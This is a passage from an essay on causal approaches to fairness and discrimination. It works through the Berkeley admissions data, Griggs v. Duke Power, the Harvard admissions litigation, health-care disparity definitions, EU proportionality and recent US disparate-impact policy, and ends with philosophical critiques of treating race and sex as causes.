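Another objection is that the members of a group and the victims of an injustice are not the same people. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, argues that indirect discrimination concerns group averages, whereas distributive justice concerns individuals. An adjustment in favour of all female applicants would help a professor's daughter who had received every encouragement, but not a miner's son whose school taught no calculus. This counts against many remedies based on sex, but less against the principle itself, which could require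 a university to look at each applicant's schooling.

Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that if indirect discrimination is unjust in itself, justice must require strict equality, which seems to recommend making some people worse off even when nobody gains. Berkeley could have closed the gap in the six departments by withdrawing 381 offers from men and giving none of them to women. Hellman's principle doesn't recommend withdrawing the offers, because that would not help any woman who had suffered an injustice.

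### Social meaning and subordination

Accurate selection can also cause future harm. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, observes that if merit is unevenly distributed, a procedure that tracks it accurately will reproduce the uneven pattern, while a more random procedure would not. He distinguishes the complaint about compounding injustice from the worry that such patterns undermine people's equal status. A university might worry about equal status in a country where nearly all engineers are men, even if no living woman had suffered an injustice at school.

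In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022) treat a group's status as central to discrimination. They suggest that an action or policy is discriminatory if it acts on or reinforces either the group's low position in a hierarchy or harmful social meanings attached to the group, such as stereotypes about women.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of an employer who refuses to hire anyone who dresses androgynously. The employer rejects men and women alike, so changing an applicant's sex while keeping the androgynous clothes would not change the decision. A method that measures only the direct effect of sex could therefore detect no discrimination. They still regard the policy as sex discrimination because it enforces ideas about how men and women ought to look. A strength of their view is that it can explain this case.

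But people disagree about social meanings. One person sees a women's college as a refuge, and another sees it as a sign that women can't compete with men. Some discrimination also seems wrong without involving a hierarchy. If department A quietly favoured women in 1973, some men lost places because of their sex, even though the favouritism did not reinforce a belief that men are inferior.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann say they are not defending a full theory of discrimination. Subordination may work better as one ground among several. In *Faces of Inequality*, the philosopher Sophia Moreau treats subordination as a plausible starting point within a pluralist theory, which holds that discrimination can be wrong for more than one reason.

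### Applying the five grounds to Berkeley

The table applies each ground to the path through department, under each of the four accounts of why that path exists. Some entries are open to argument.

| Account | Responsibility | Choice | Relevance | Compounding | Social meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women had long preferred those subjects | Fair | Fair, except on Roemer's version | Fair | Fair | Fair |
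| Schools and families steered them | Fair for the college, unfair for society | Unfair | Fair | Unfair, but other reasons may outweigh this | Unfair |
| Departments put them off | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| The university cut places in the subjects they chose | The college must justify the cuts | Unfair, since women did not choose the cuts | Depends on the reason for the cuts | No earlier injustice to compound | Unfair if the cuts reflect a low opinion of women's subjects |

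All five grounds count against departments that put women off. The department was responsible, the women who stayed away had no fair choice, and a hostile reputation serves no academic purpose. A committee that then rejected more of these women because they had applied to a crowded department instead would add to the harm. The grounds also agree about long-standing preferences, except for Roemer's view that a difference between men and women as groups is always a circumstance.

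The ethical grounds lead to the most disagreement about steering by schools and families, the explanation that Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell believed. Part of this disagreement disappears once people say whether they are judging the university or society. The rest is a practical dispute about whether the university should have expanded the crowded departments or offered extra mathematics courses. Someone who cares only about who caused the harm will think the university had no duty to do either, while someone persuaded by Hellman will see a reason to act and will want to know the cost.

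If the university cut places, the grounds give less guidance. It might have cut them because demand for graduates was falling, or because administrators thought subjects popular with women mattered less. Hellman's principle doesn't apply if nobody had wronged these women before, although the cuts could themselves be a new injustice.

The direct path from sex to admission is also harder to judge than it looks. If a committee marks women down, all five grounds count against it. But in department A, women's admission rate was twenty percentage points higher than men's. If the applicants were equally strong, three grounds count against the committee: it was responsible for the difference, the men had not chosen their sex, and sex was irrelevant to graduate work. The other two probably don't, because favouring women neither compounds an injustice against men nor reinforces a low opinion of them.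 Some people will take this as a defence of department A, and others as a reason to doubt that those two grounds are enough.

### How a path can be partly fair

A path can be partly fair because several kinds of influence run along it. Suppose historians found that schools and families accounted for half of the difference between men's and women's applications, hostile departments for a fifth, and long-standing preferences for the rest, in the same proportions for every department. The effect through department, at men's admission rates, is −14.3 points. How much of it is unfair would depend on the ground:

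| How one judges the path | Unfair part |
|---|---|
| The college answers only for its own conduct | 2.9 points |
| Steering and hostility are both unfair, whether as limits on choice or as earlier injustices | 10.0 points |
| Roemer's version of choice | 14.3 points |

This calculation also assumes that the effects of the influences add together, which they may not. A girl might have pursued engineering despite either a discouraging teacher or a hostile department alone, but given it up because she faced both.

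When a path is partly fair and partly unfair, Chiappa and Gillam correct the mediator instead of discarding it, much as in the earlier example of one rejected applicant. This correction still requires someone to decide how large the unfair part is.

The effect along a path may also be acceptable only up to some amount. Nabi and Shpitser let the user set limits on how much discrimination to tolerate. In their study of reoffending, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds by 1.3. They required this number to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, limits that the data did not determine, and the accuracy of the predictions fell from 67.8% to 66.4%.

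An institution can turn a small difference between groups into a large one when it converts a probability into a yes or a no. Suppose a model gives every woman a 49% chance of completing a degree and every man a 51% chance, and the university admits everyone above 50%. It would admit all of the men and none of the women. *Mind the Gap* (2024) separates a path's influence on the score from the further difference that the cut-off creates. Under "weak business necessity", a path is allowed to affect the score but not to contribute to that further difference. Under "strong business necessity", it is allowed to do both. One could reasonably think it fair for scores to differ by two percentage points but unfair to turn that into a hundred-point difference in admission rates.

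### Two worldviews about measurement

The grounds are harder to apply if nobody knows whether the records measure people correctly. In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian distinguished the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as talent for research, from the available measurements, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so people have to make assumptions about how they relate to the measurements.

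One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that measurements accurately reflect the qualities they are meant to measure. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in those qualities, so any difference between groups in the measurements must come from the measurement process.

Suppose men average 65 on an entrance test and women 60. On the first worldview, the men are better prepared, while on the second, the test understates women's preparation by five points. Testing another million people would not show which is right, because both worldviews fit the same scores. A second test might show the same gap because it had the same fault. If women who scored 60 later did as well in their courses as men who scored 65, that would be better evidence that the test was at fault, but only if the people marking the courses were fair to both. The gap could also be partly real,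 with three points reflecting preparation and two due to the test.

Friedler and her colleagues allowed for a second reading of "we're all equal", in which groups may really differ, but decision-makers should treat them as if they did not, because people aren't responsible for the causes of the difference. Read this way, the statement is a moral rule much like Roemer's, and no measurement could confirm or refute it.

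The two readings are easy to confuse. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, train models on data adjusted to resemble a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, in which the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome along any path. They say that assuming equal outcomes can be justified if the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. Biased data collection makes the records wrong, whereas discrimination can leave people worse off even when the records are accurate. Someone who believes that every test score is accurate can still object, as Hellman does, to what the scores reflect. Leininger and colleagues also mention a version of their world that keeps the effects along admissible paths, but using it requires knowing which paths are admissible.

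### What people consider fair

Nabi and Shpitser call human intuition the "gold standard" for judging an approach to fairness, and Plečko and Bareinboim expect a consensus to settle which paths are allowed. Both suggestions are less useful because people disagree.

Nina Grgić-Hlača, Elissa Redmiles and colleagues surveyed 576 people for *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). They asked whether it is fair for an algorithm that predicts reoffending to use various facts about a defendant, such as the criminal records of friends and relatives. They also asked about eight properties of each fact, including whether it was relevant, reliable, chosen by the defendant, or caused by belonging to a sensitive group. A person's answers about these properties predicted with more than 85% accuracy whether that person considered it fair to use the fact.

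The respondents nevertheless disagreed considerably about fairness. Since a single model could predict most of their judgements, they seem to have weighed the properties in similar ways and disagreed more about which features had those properties. For example, two people may agree that relevance matters but disagree about whether a defendant's friends are relevant. Evidence could reduce such disagreement. But the survey asked about features rather than paths, and a feature such as a criminal record can lie on several paths.

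In a later study, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people's political views and personal experience of bail decisions affected their judgements about which features a bail algorithm may use. A university that asked a panel about its admissions could therefore get a different answer by choosing different panel members.

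In *Shallow Meritocracy* (2025), the economist Peter Andre tested how people judge choices that circumstances have shaped. Americans decided how much money workers deserved for their effort, knowing that some had faced conditions that discouraged hard work. On average, they rewarded equal effort equally, regardless of those conditions. If people think about university applications in the same way, many would call the path through department fair even if they knew schools had steered women away from engineering.

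Even complete agreement wouldn't show that a path is fair. In the first half of the twentieth century, many American school boards dismissed female teachers who married, and plenty of people thought this reasonable. If everybody had thought so, the teachers would still have had a good objection to the path from sex through marriage to dismissal. People can also agree because they share a false belief, such as that married women don't need the money.

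Surveys can still show which objections a university will have to answer, and which of them more evidence might resolve. Some of Andre's participants thought effort deserves the same reward whatever lies behind it. Others realised that discouragement had affected how hard people worked, but ignored it because they couldn't know what each worker would have done without it. Better evidence about this might change the second group's minds, but not the first group's.

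## How courts and health researchers have drawn the line

Courts have to rule while people still disagree about the ethics, and health researchers have to decide which differences between patients to report as a problem. Both have had to classify causal paths, though judges rarely use that term, and both have published their reasons.

### A diploma at a power station

When the lawsuit began, 95 people worked at Duke Power's Dan River station in North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 the company openly kept Black workers in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. Those departments had required a high school education from new employees since 1955. When the company dropped its racial rule, it extended this requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. It also added two aptitude tests for new employees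 on 2 July 1965, the day the federal ban on employment discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, took effect.

Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The path at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971) was

race → schooling → diploma → job

The diploma is a mediator. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court knew that this gap existed because Black workers had "long received inferior education in segregated schools". Nobody has equally good evidence about why men and women applied to different departments at Berkeley.

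Duke Power lost because of the last arrow, from diploma to job. The history of the schools didn't settle the case, because the Court held that Congress had not meant to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications. But the company had adopted the diploma requirement without studying whether graduates did the work better, and a vice president testified only that the company expected it to improve the workforce in general. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions.

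Lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court replied that good intentions do not rescue a requirement that works against a minority and has nothing to do with ability to do the job. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out before criticising how regulators have applied them:

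1. The worker identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity. An unequal workforce is not enough. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim against an Alaskan salmon cannery that rested only on the racial make-up of its different jobs.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

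Duke Power would fail at the second step. If diplomas had predicted good work, the company could probably have kept requiring them, even though the schools would have been just as unjust. The test therefore gives most weight to relevance. Hellman's objection to compounding an injustice has some force at the third step, but only when the employer loses nothing by avoiding the injustice.

The diploma requirement could point to discrimination in two ways. It may itself have been discriminatory, because it carried the effects of segregated schooling into the workplace for no good reason. Or it may have been evidence of a hidden motive, since the company had segregated its jobs for as long as the law allowed and could have been looking for a substitute. The Court relied on the requirement's effects and did not need to find a motive.

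To apply the three steps to Berkeley, somebody would have to name a practice. Applicants choose their own departments, so the obvious practice to name is how the university distributes places among departments. Berkeley would then have to show that this distribution served a purpose.

### One rating at Harvard

In the Harvard case, two economists disagreed about whether a mediator belonged in the analysis. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued the university in 2014 and alleged, among other things, that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. Peter Arcidiacono analysed the admissions records for the group, and David Card did so for Harvard. Both applied logistic regression to the same database of more than 150,000 domestic applicants over six years. This method estimates how a variable is related to the chance of admission when the other variables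 in the model stay the same.

Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant a personal rating, which covered qualities such as character, leadership and grit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) recorded that, excluding recruited athletes, 22.6% of white applicants and 18% of Asian Americans received one of the top two personal ratings. But 46% of white applicants and more than 60% of Asian Americans received one of the top two academic ratings.

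Arcidiacono left the personal rating out because he thought race influenced it. If officers marked Asian Americans down, a model that compares only applicants with equal ratings would hide the harm. Card included the rating, and in his expert report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* he called it an important factor in admissions and its exclusion "not justified". The rating contains information about essays and recommendations found nowhere else in the data. If the qualities they describe differ between groups, leaving out the rating will make that difference look like discrimination.

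A simple calculation shows how much can depend on this choice. Arcidiacono's model gave the average Asian American applicant a 17.8% chance of a strong personal rating, and a 21.6% chance if race had made no difference. Suppose Harvard admitted 20% of applicants with strong ratings and 3% of the rest, which are invented figures. The chance of admission would be

0.178 × 20 + 0.822 × 3 ≈ 6.0% with the racial difference in ratings, and

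0.216 × 20 + 0.784 × 3 ≈ 6.7% without it.

If the model omits the rating, the estimated penalty is about two thirds of a percentage point. Including the rating reduces the estimate to zero, because everyone with the same rating has the same chance.

The economists' real models gave these results:

| Model | Personal rating | Estimated effect of being Asian American rather than white |
|---|---|---|
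| Arcidiacono's | Left out | Negative and statistically significant |
| Card's | Included | Slightly negative overall, not significant, and slightly positive in three of the six years |
| The court's | Left out | Slightly negative and significant |
| The court's | Included | Slightly negative and not significant |

Arcidiacono has since estimated that without the penalty, Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate, or about one percentage point above an admission rate of 5.5%. The court added one of Arcidiacono's refinements to Card's model and found an effect well below one percentage point, with or without the rating.

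In the court's model, including the rating was enough to change whether the result was statistically significant. Including it mattered less in Arcidiacono's model, where it cut the penalty by less than half. The economists' main other disagreement was over whether to include recruited athletes, children of alumni and other favoured applicants, who made up about 30% of those admitted. Card included them and Arcidiacono did not.

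The district court called both approaches to the personal rating reasonable and tried to find out why the ratings differed. Some evidence counted against Harvard. Alumni interviewers had given white and Asian American applicants strong personal ratings about equally often, and Harvard offered no model of its own in which the gap in the officers' ratings disappeared. But recommendation letters seemed to explain part of the gap. Among applicants with the second-highest academic rating, about 43% of white students and 37% of Asian Americans had very strong recommendations. The court concluded that most of the gap in personal ratings probably came from such letters, from other factors that predated the application, or from real differences in the qualities Harvard was looking for. It admitted that it could not calculate how much came from bias among the officers.

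Some of the influence of race may therefore have run along this path:

race → teacher's letter → personal rating → admission

The court wrote that Harvard's admissions officers "are not responsible" for any effect of race that reached them through the recommendation letters. This applies the principle that a college is responsible only for its own conduct. Someone who thinks a university should protect applicants from their teachers' stereotypes would consider this path unfair and want a measure that includes it.

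The district court ruled for Harvard and an appeals court agreed. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the university without deciding which economist was right. Harvard openly gave some applicants an advantage because of their race, and the Court held that this was unlawful whatever the personal rating showed. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as they judge each applicant as an individual. The Court prohibited the direct path from race to admission but allowed one that runs through an applicant's experience and essay.

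### Need and preference in health care

Health researchers have been more explicit about which variables they accept as explanations. In *Unequal Treatment* (2003), the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, distinguished a difference in care from a disparity. If white patients have more heart operations than Black patients, that is a difference. The disparity is the part of that difference that is not due to clinical need, the suitability of the treatment or patients' preferences. It includes the effects of doctors' prejudices and of how health systems operate.

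Income and insurance are harder to classify. The Institute's formal definition also excluded differences due to "access-related factors", because its committee was studying how patients fared once they could get care. But when Thomas McGuire and colleagues turned the definition into a statistical method in 2006, they counted differences that arose through income and education as part of the disparity.

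Naihua Duan and colleagues describe this choice in general terms in *Disparities in Defining Disparities* (2008). Before estimating anything, the researcher classifies each variable as "allowable" or "non-allowable". Only differences due to non-allowable variables count as disparity.

Take an invented hospital that offers an operation to the following shares of patients, whatever their race:

| | Good insurance | Poor insurance |
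|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 75% | 50% |
| Mildly ill | 35% | 10% |

Of the white patients, 40% are severely ill and 80% have good insurance. Of the Black patients, 60% are severely ill and 40% have good insurance. In both groups, the share with good insurance is the same at either level of illness. Among the severely ill, the hospital therefore operates on 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70% of white patients and 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60% of Black patients. Among the mildly ill, the rates are 30% and 20%. Overall, it operates on 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46% of white patients and 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44% of Black patients.

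| Allowable variables | Patients compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 2 points |
| Illness | Those who are equally ill | 10 points |
| Illness and insurance | Those who are equally ill and equally insured | 0 points |

The overall gap is small only because the Black patients are more often severely ill and so need the operation more. Someone who thinks care should depend only on need will report a disparity of ten points, while someone who also accepts insurance as a reason for unequal treatment will report none.

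Declaring which variables are allowable is not always enough, because the variables can affect one another. People who fall ill may lose their jobs and their insurance, and lack of insurance may make them more ill. Duan and colleagues proposed one measure for when allowable variables influence non-allowable ones and another for the reverse. They showed that the two measures can differ by any amount, and warned that researchers usually can't tell from data which assumption is right.

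In *Meaningful Causal Decompositions in Health Equity Research*, the epidemiologist John Jackson (2021) studied how far a disparity would shrink if somebody changed one of its causes, such as how readily doctors increase the treatment of patients with high blood pressure. He also distinguished the variables that may justify different treatment from those that may justify different outcomes, which need not be the same. For example, a researcher might accept that doctors should consider a patient's diabetes when choosing a dose, but not that a group with more diabetes should have worse blood pressure. Jackson treats the choice of both sets of variables as a value judgement that researchers should state.

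Patient preference is the allowable variable most like the choice of department at Berkeley. A patient may refuse surgery because she has thought about the risks, or because doctors have treated her badly before. *Unequal Treatment* reported that minority patients refused treatment somewhat more often, but that the differences were generally small and did not fully explain the disparities. Where refusal rates differ more, calling preference allowable would excuse a hospital whose own conduct had led patients to refuse.

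A declared list lets readers see which variables were chosen and makes it harder to choose them for the result they give, though it doesn't make the choice correct. Harvard accused Arcidiacono of doing this when he left out the favoured applicants.

### Proportionality in Europe

European Union law also prohibits neutral-looking practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify them. To be justified under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a practice must have a legitimate aim, and the means must be appropriate and necessary. Courts may also consider whether the harm is out of proportion to the aim.

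In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. The company said people in the district had tampered with meters. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting safety were legitimate aims. It left the Bulgarian court to check whether less restrictive methods would work. If none would, the Bulgarian court had to decide whether the practice still did too much harm to residents, who had an interest in reading their own meters and were treated as suspects.

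Duke Power would probably have lost under EU law too, because it could not show that diplomas were an appropriate way to find good workers. The two systems differ more when a practice works. An American employer with a sufficient business need wins if nobody can point to an equally effective alternative. In the EU, an organisation that meets the same conditions can still lose because the practice does too much harm for what the organisation gains.

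This last comparison is hard to express as a property of a variable. In *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) suggest having experts sort mediators into "explaining" and "proxy" variables, much like the resolving variables and proxies of Kilbertus and colleagues. In their example, an employer may use records of community service, but not home addresses, to justify a disparity between people of different political beliefs. One explaining variable makes a whole path acceptable, so a job-related diploma would excuse everything that came before it, including segregated schools. The rule also ignores degrees of harm. Past tampering might explain why CHEZ wanted protected meters, but it doesn't show that seven metres was a proportionate height.

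Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU discrimination law in general is hard to translate into code. They reviewed European cases and found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage has to be, what evidence to accept and whether the practice is justified. The courts have set no consistent thresholds, so programmers have no rule to implement. Wachter and her colleagues recommend that developers report a standard statistic to help courts see a disparity, and that people judge whether it is justified.

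Their argument is convincing about the law as it stands, though legislators could make parts of the law more mechanical. Since 1978, American regulators have, as a rule of thumb, treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. The diploma figures in North Carolina give a ratio of 12 to 34, or about 35%. A computer can check that ratio, but it only helps with the first of the three steps in an American case. Whether the requirement is necessary still depends on what the job involves and how much inconvenience an employer should have to accept.

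### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government has turned against disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then moved to close charges that alleged only disparate impact. Kincade's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* describes this as scaling back enforcement without entirely abandoning it.

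In December 2025, without inviting public comment, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program). The Transportation Department followed on 10 June 2026 (HR Law Watch, *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In June the EEOC adopted a plan that gives disparate-impact claims low priority, which Colosimo calls one of the largest shifts in enforcement in decades (*EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, 2026). In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

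The Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 that set out the three steps also explains the legal reasoning. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will start adjusting their decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had broken the law. In causal terms, an employer under pressure to remove an indirect path from race to its decisions may create a direct one.

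This is a real danger when a test is useful but its usefulness is hard to prove. The danger was much smaller at Duke Power, which could have complied without considering anyone's race, by dropping a requirement it had no evidence for.

To avoid the danger, the Office of Legal Counsel would make the second step much easier for employers. A practice would only have to be a rational or helpful way of serving a valid purpose, and disparate impact would be used to expose practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. In its opinion, the Office lists several requirements that officials should presume to be job-related, including aptitude tests and high school graduation, the kinds of requirement that Duke Power lost over. The Office tries to reconcile this with the 1971 ruling by pointing to signs of the company's bad intent, such as its segregated facilities and the date on which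 it introduced the tests. Those signs existed, but the Supreme Court had said that the requirements would fail even without discriminatory intent.

The opinion does not bind Congress or the courts. The law firm Ogletree notes that it does not change Title VII, and Taft, another firm, points out in *Executive Order 14281* that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal and state law. Seyfarth Shaw expects the EEOC's withdrawal to create an opening for private lawsuits over hiring software.

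Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before the change of policy, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She warns that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. A law aimed at likely intentional discrimination would have trouble with these cases, because a model can learn a pointless requirement from old hiring records without anyone wanting it to.

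### What legal permission shows

Until 2 July 1965, Title VII did not prevent Duke Power from reserving its better jobs for white workers, but the practice was no fairer before that date than after it. The Supreme Court later held the company's diploma requirement unlawful, while the Justice Department now treats it as presumptively acceptable. A company that copied its list of permitted paths from federal policy would have had to reclassify this one in June 2026, even though the path was the same and the facts about North Carolina's schools in the 1950s had not changed.

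A defendant can also win for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Harvard won on the personal rating partly because the evidence could not separate bias in the admissions office from other causes. That is a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, but it leaves open whether the ratings were fair. A ruling on Harvard's responsibility also doesn't settle whether teachers wronged the students they wrote about.

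Courts are still worth consulting because they can compel an organisation to hand over records that outside researchers never see, and because each side has an incentive to find the weaknesses in the other's evidence. The most useful fact in the Duke Power case was that people without diplomas were already doing the work well. Anyone judging a different employer's diploma requirement can check whether the same is true there.

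The law also limits what an institution can do about a path it considers unfair. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden American employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-off scores by race or sex. An employer who concluded that a test understated women's ability by five points could replace the test, but could not add five points to every woman's score.

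## Whether the causal facts can be separated from the moral judgement

The Berkeley graph has an arrow from sex to department. An analyst draws this arrow, measures the influence along it, and then asks whether that influence is fair. This order assumes that one can find out what sex causes before deciding how people ought to treat women and men. Several philosophers and legal scholars deny this. Some of them also think the arrow is a mistake, because they see the tendency of women and men to choose different subjects as part of what sex is in our society rather than an effect of it.

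### What sex and race consist of

Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the usual definition of racial discrimination is wrong. Under that definition, discrimination occurs when others would have treated a person differently if the person's race had been different and everything else the same. Earlier critics mostly objected that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, objects to keeping "everything else" the same. If race is a position in a social order, it includes where people can live, how the police treat them and what employers expect of them. A researcher who makes a Black person and a white person identical in all these respects would then be leaving much of what race is out of the comparison.

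Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an argument about causal graphs. They distinguish causing something from constituting it, which means being part of what makes it the thing it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but August doesn't cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is by definition a summer month there. Similarly, hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule, and removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which behaves differently.

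Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose a researcher draws arrows from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and "believes the Pope is infallible", and from all three to an outcome such as getting a job. Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that changing one variable may affect another through the arrows, but must not itself be a change to the other. It should therefore be possible, at least in thought, to send all Catholics to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays without changing what "Catholic" means or how being Catholic affects employers. They find this absurd, because Mass and the papacy are part of what Catholicism is.

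They think the Berkeley graph makes the same mistake by treating "sex" as a bodily trait that somehow leads people to apply to different departments. In their view, being a woman is also a social position, and part of that position is that people associate mathematics with men ("math is a male-y thing", as they put it) and that fewer women than men apply to study it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a committee that rejects applicants with attached earlobes. That would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but few people would equate it with rejecting women, because earlobes have no social significance in our society. If schools steered children with attached earlobes towards the humanities, and earlobes affected people's prospects in many other ways, rejecting someone for their earlobes would begin to look like discrimination. They conclude that the direct path from sex to admission is objectionable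 because of the same social patterns that the graph treats as separate, indirect effects.

The example shows that one can't judge the direct path without knowing about the rest of society. It is less clear that this makes the rest of society part of what sex is. Similarly, an insult is worse if the victim has already heard it a hundred times, but the earlier insults aren't part of the latest one.

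The religious example also works better for groups than for individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recognise this and mention Clara, who is a Catholic although she hasn't been to Mass since she was six. Similarly, a woman who applies to study mathematics is still a woman. Changing the name on one application doesn't change what people think about women and mathematics, so we can still ask how a committee treats individual applicants.

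The objection is stronger when a calculation assumes a very different society. One of the Berkeley figures, an admission rate of 51.6%, combines men's choice of departments with the committees' treatment of women. It relies heavily on department A, where few applicants were women. If women had applied there as often as men, the committee might have thought about female applicants differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the treatment of women in such an imaginary world helps us judge their treatment in this one.

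A defender of causal graphs can accept much of this. They could add an arrow from the share of women among past applicants to the committee's present attitudes. That would be a reason to distrust the 51.6%, and nobody would have to decide whether the choice of department is part of what sex is.

### Perception as the cause

Many researchers avoid the question of what race is by studying the perception of race instead. Statisticians usually cite a 2011 paper by James Greiner and Donald Rubin for this approach. The cause being studied is what an employer or prosecutor believes about someone's race. Résumé experiments fit the approach well because the applicant's schooling and work history are already set when the employer reads the name. The researcher doesn't have to imagine anyone growing up as a member of another race.

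In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reply that this only moves the problem into the employer's mind. They imagine an anthropologist, Ursula, who visits a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman waving a small stick and moving her lips, and records who screams. Half of the viewers see the woman with a pointed hat and a warty nose, and half see her without them.

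Viewers who notice the hat see a witch casting a spell with a wand, while the others see a woman waving a branch and talking to herself. The woman's movements are identical, but seeing her as a witch changes what the stick and the words mean, so Ursula hasn't kept "everything else" the same. Officially, a witch in this society is anyone who weighs less than a duck. If viewers learned only the woman's weight from the hat and warts, both groups would see the same behaviour and differ only in how heavy they thought she was.

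Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race often works like this. They cite experiments in which distinctively Black names also led people to make assumptions about class and criminal records. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads two files with the same number of earlier arrests, one for a Black man and one for a white man.

The same arrest record may not mean the same thing for Black and white men. Suppose 10% of the young men in a city are burglars, whatever their race, and the police have arrested 60% of the burglars, 5% of the innocent white men and 20% of the innocent Black men.

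| Out of 100 men | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Burglars with an arrest | 6 | 6 |
| Innocent men with an arrest | 4.5 | 18 |
| Share of arrested men who are burglars | 57% | 25% |

An earlier arrest is much weaker evidence against the Black man. A prosecutor who knows this might be less likely to charge him than a white man with the same record. An experiment that changed only the race stated in the file would then show that race affected the decision, to the disadvantage of white men. A prosecutor who ignored race would show no such effect, but would give the Black man's arrest more weight than it deserves.

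Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite research in which prosecutors were more likely to charge white people arrested for minor offences than Black people arrested on the same charges with the same number of earlier arrests. On the standard account, that is discrimination against white people. But it might not be discrimination if prosecutors are allowed to take into account that police arrest Black people more readily.

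Adding information doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose both files say that the police made the arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find that location unremarkable in the Black man's file and surprising in the white man's, so adding the same detail to both files can create a new difference between them.

A researcher testing for discrimination therefore needs a theory of race, to identify what a decision-maker perceives along with it, and a theory of just treatment, to decide which of those perceptions the decision-maker may act on. Suppose a name like Jamal makes employers think an applicant is poor. Two researchers may measure different things here and both call the result "the effect of race". One wants the full effect of perceiving race, and should let the belief about poverty vary with the name. The other thinks employers may legitimately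 consider poverty, and would tell employers each applicant's income and measure the remaining effect of the name.

The theory of race can be partly tested by asking people what a name brings to mind, but a survey of employers could not establish what they are entitled to do with those beliefs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often leave this moral premise unstated. They include both economists in the Harvard case, who spoke of racial "tips" and "penalties" without defending the standard of equal treatment they used to measure them. Hu argues in *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* that technical frameworks appeal to lawyers because the law has to reach decisions even when nobody can settle the moral disputes involved, and these frameworks offer a way around those disputes.

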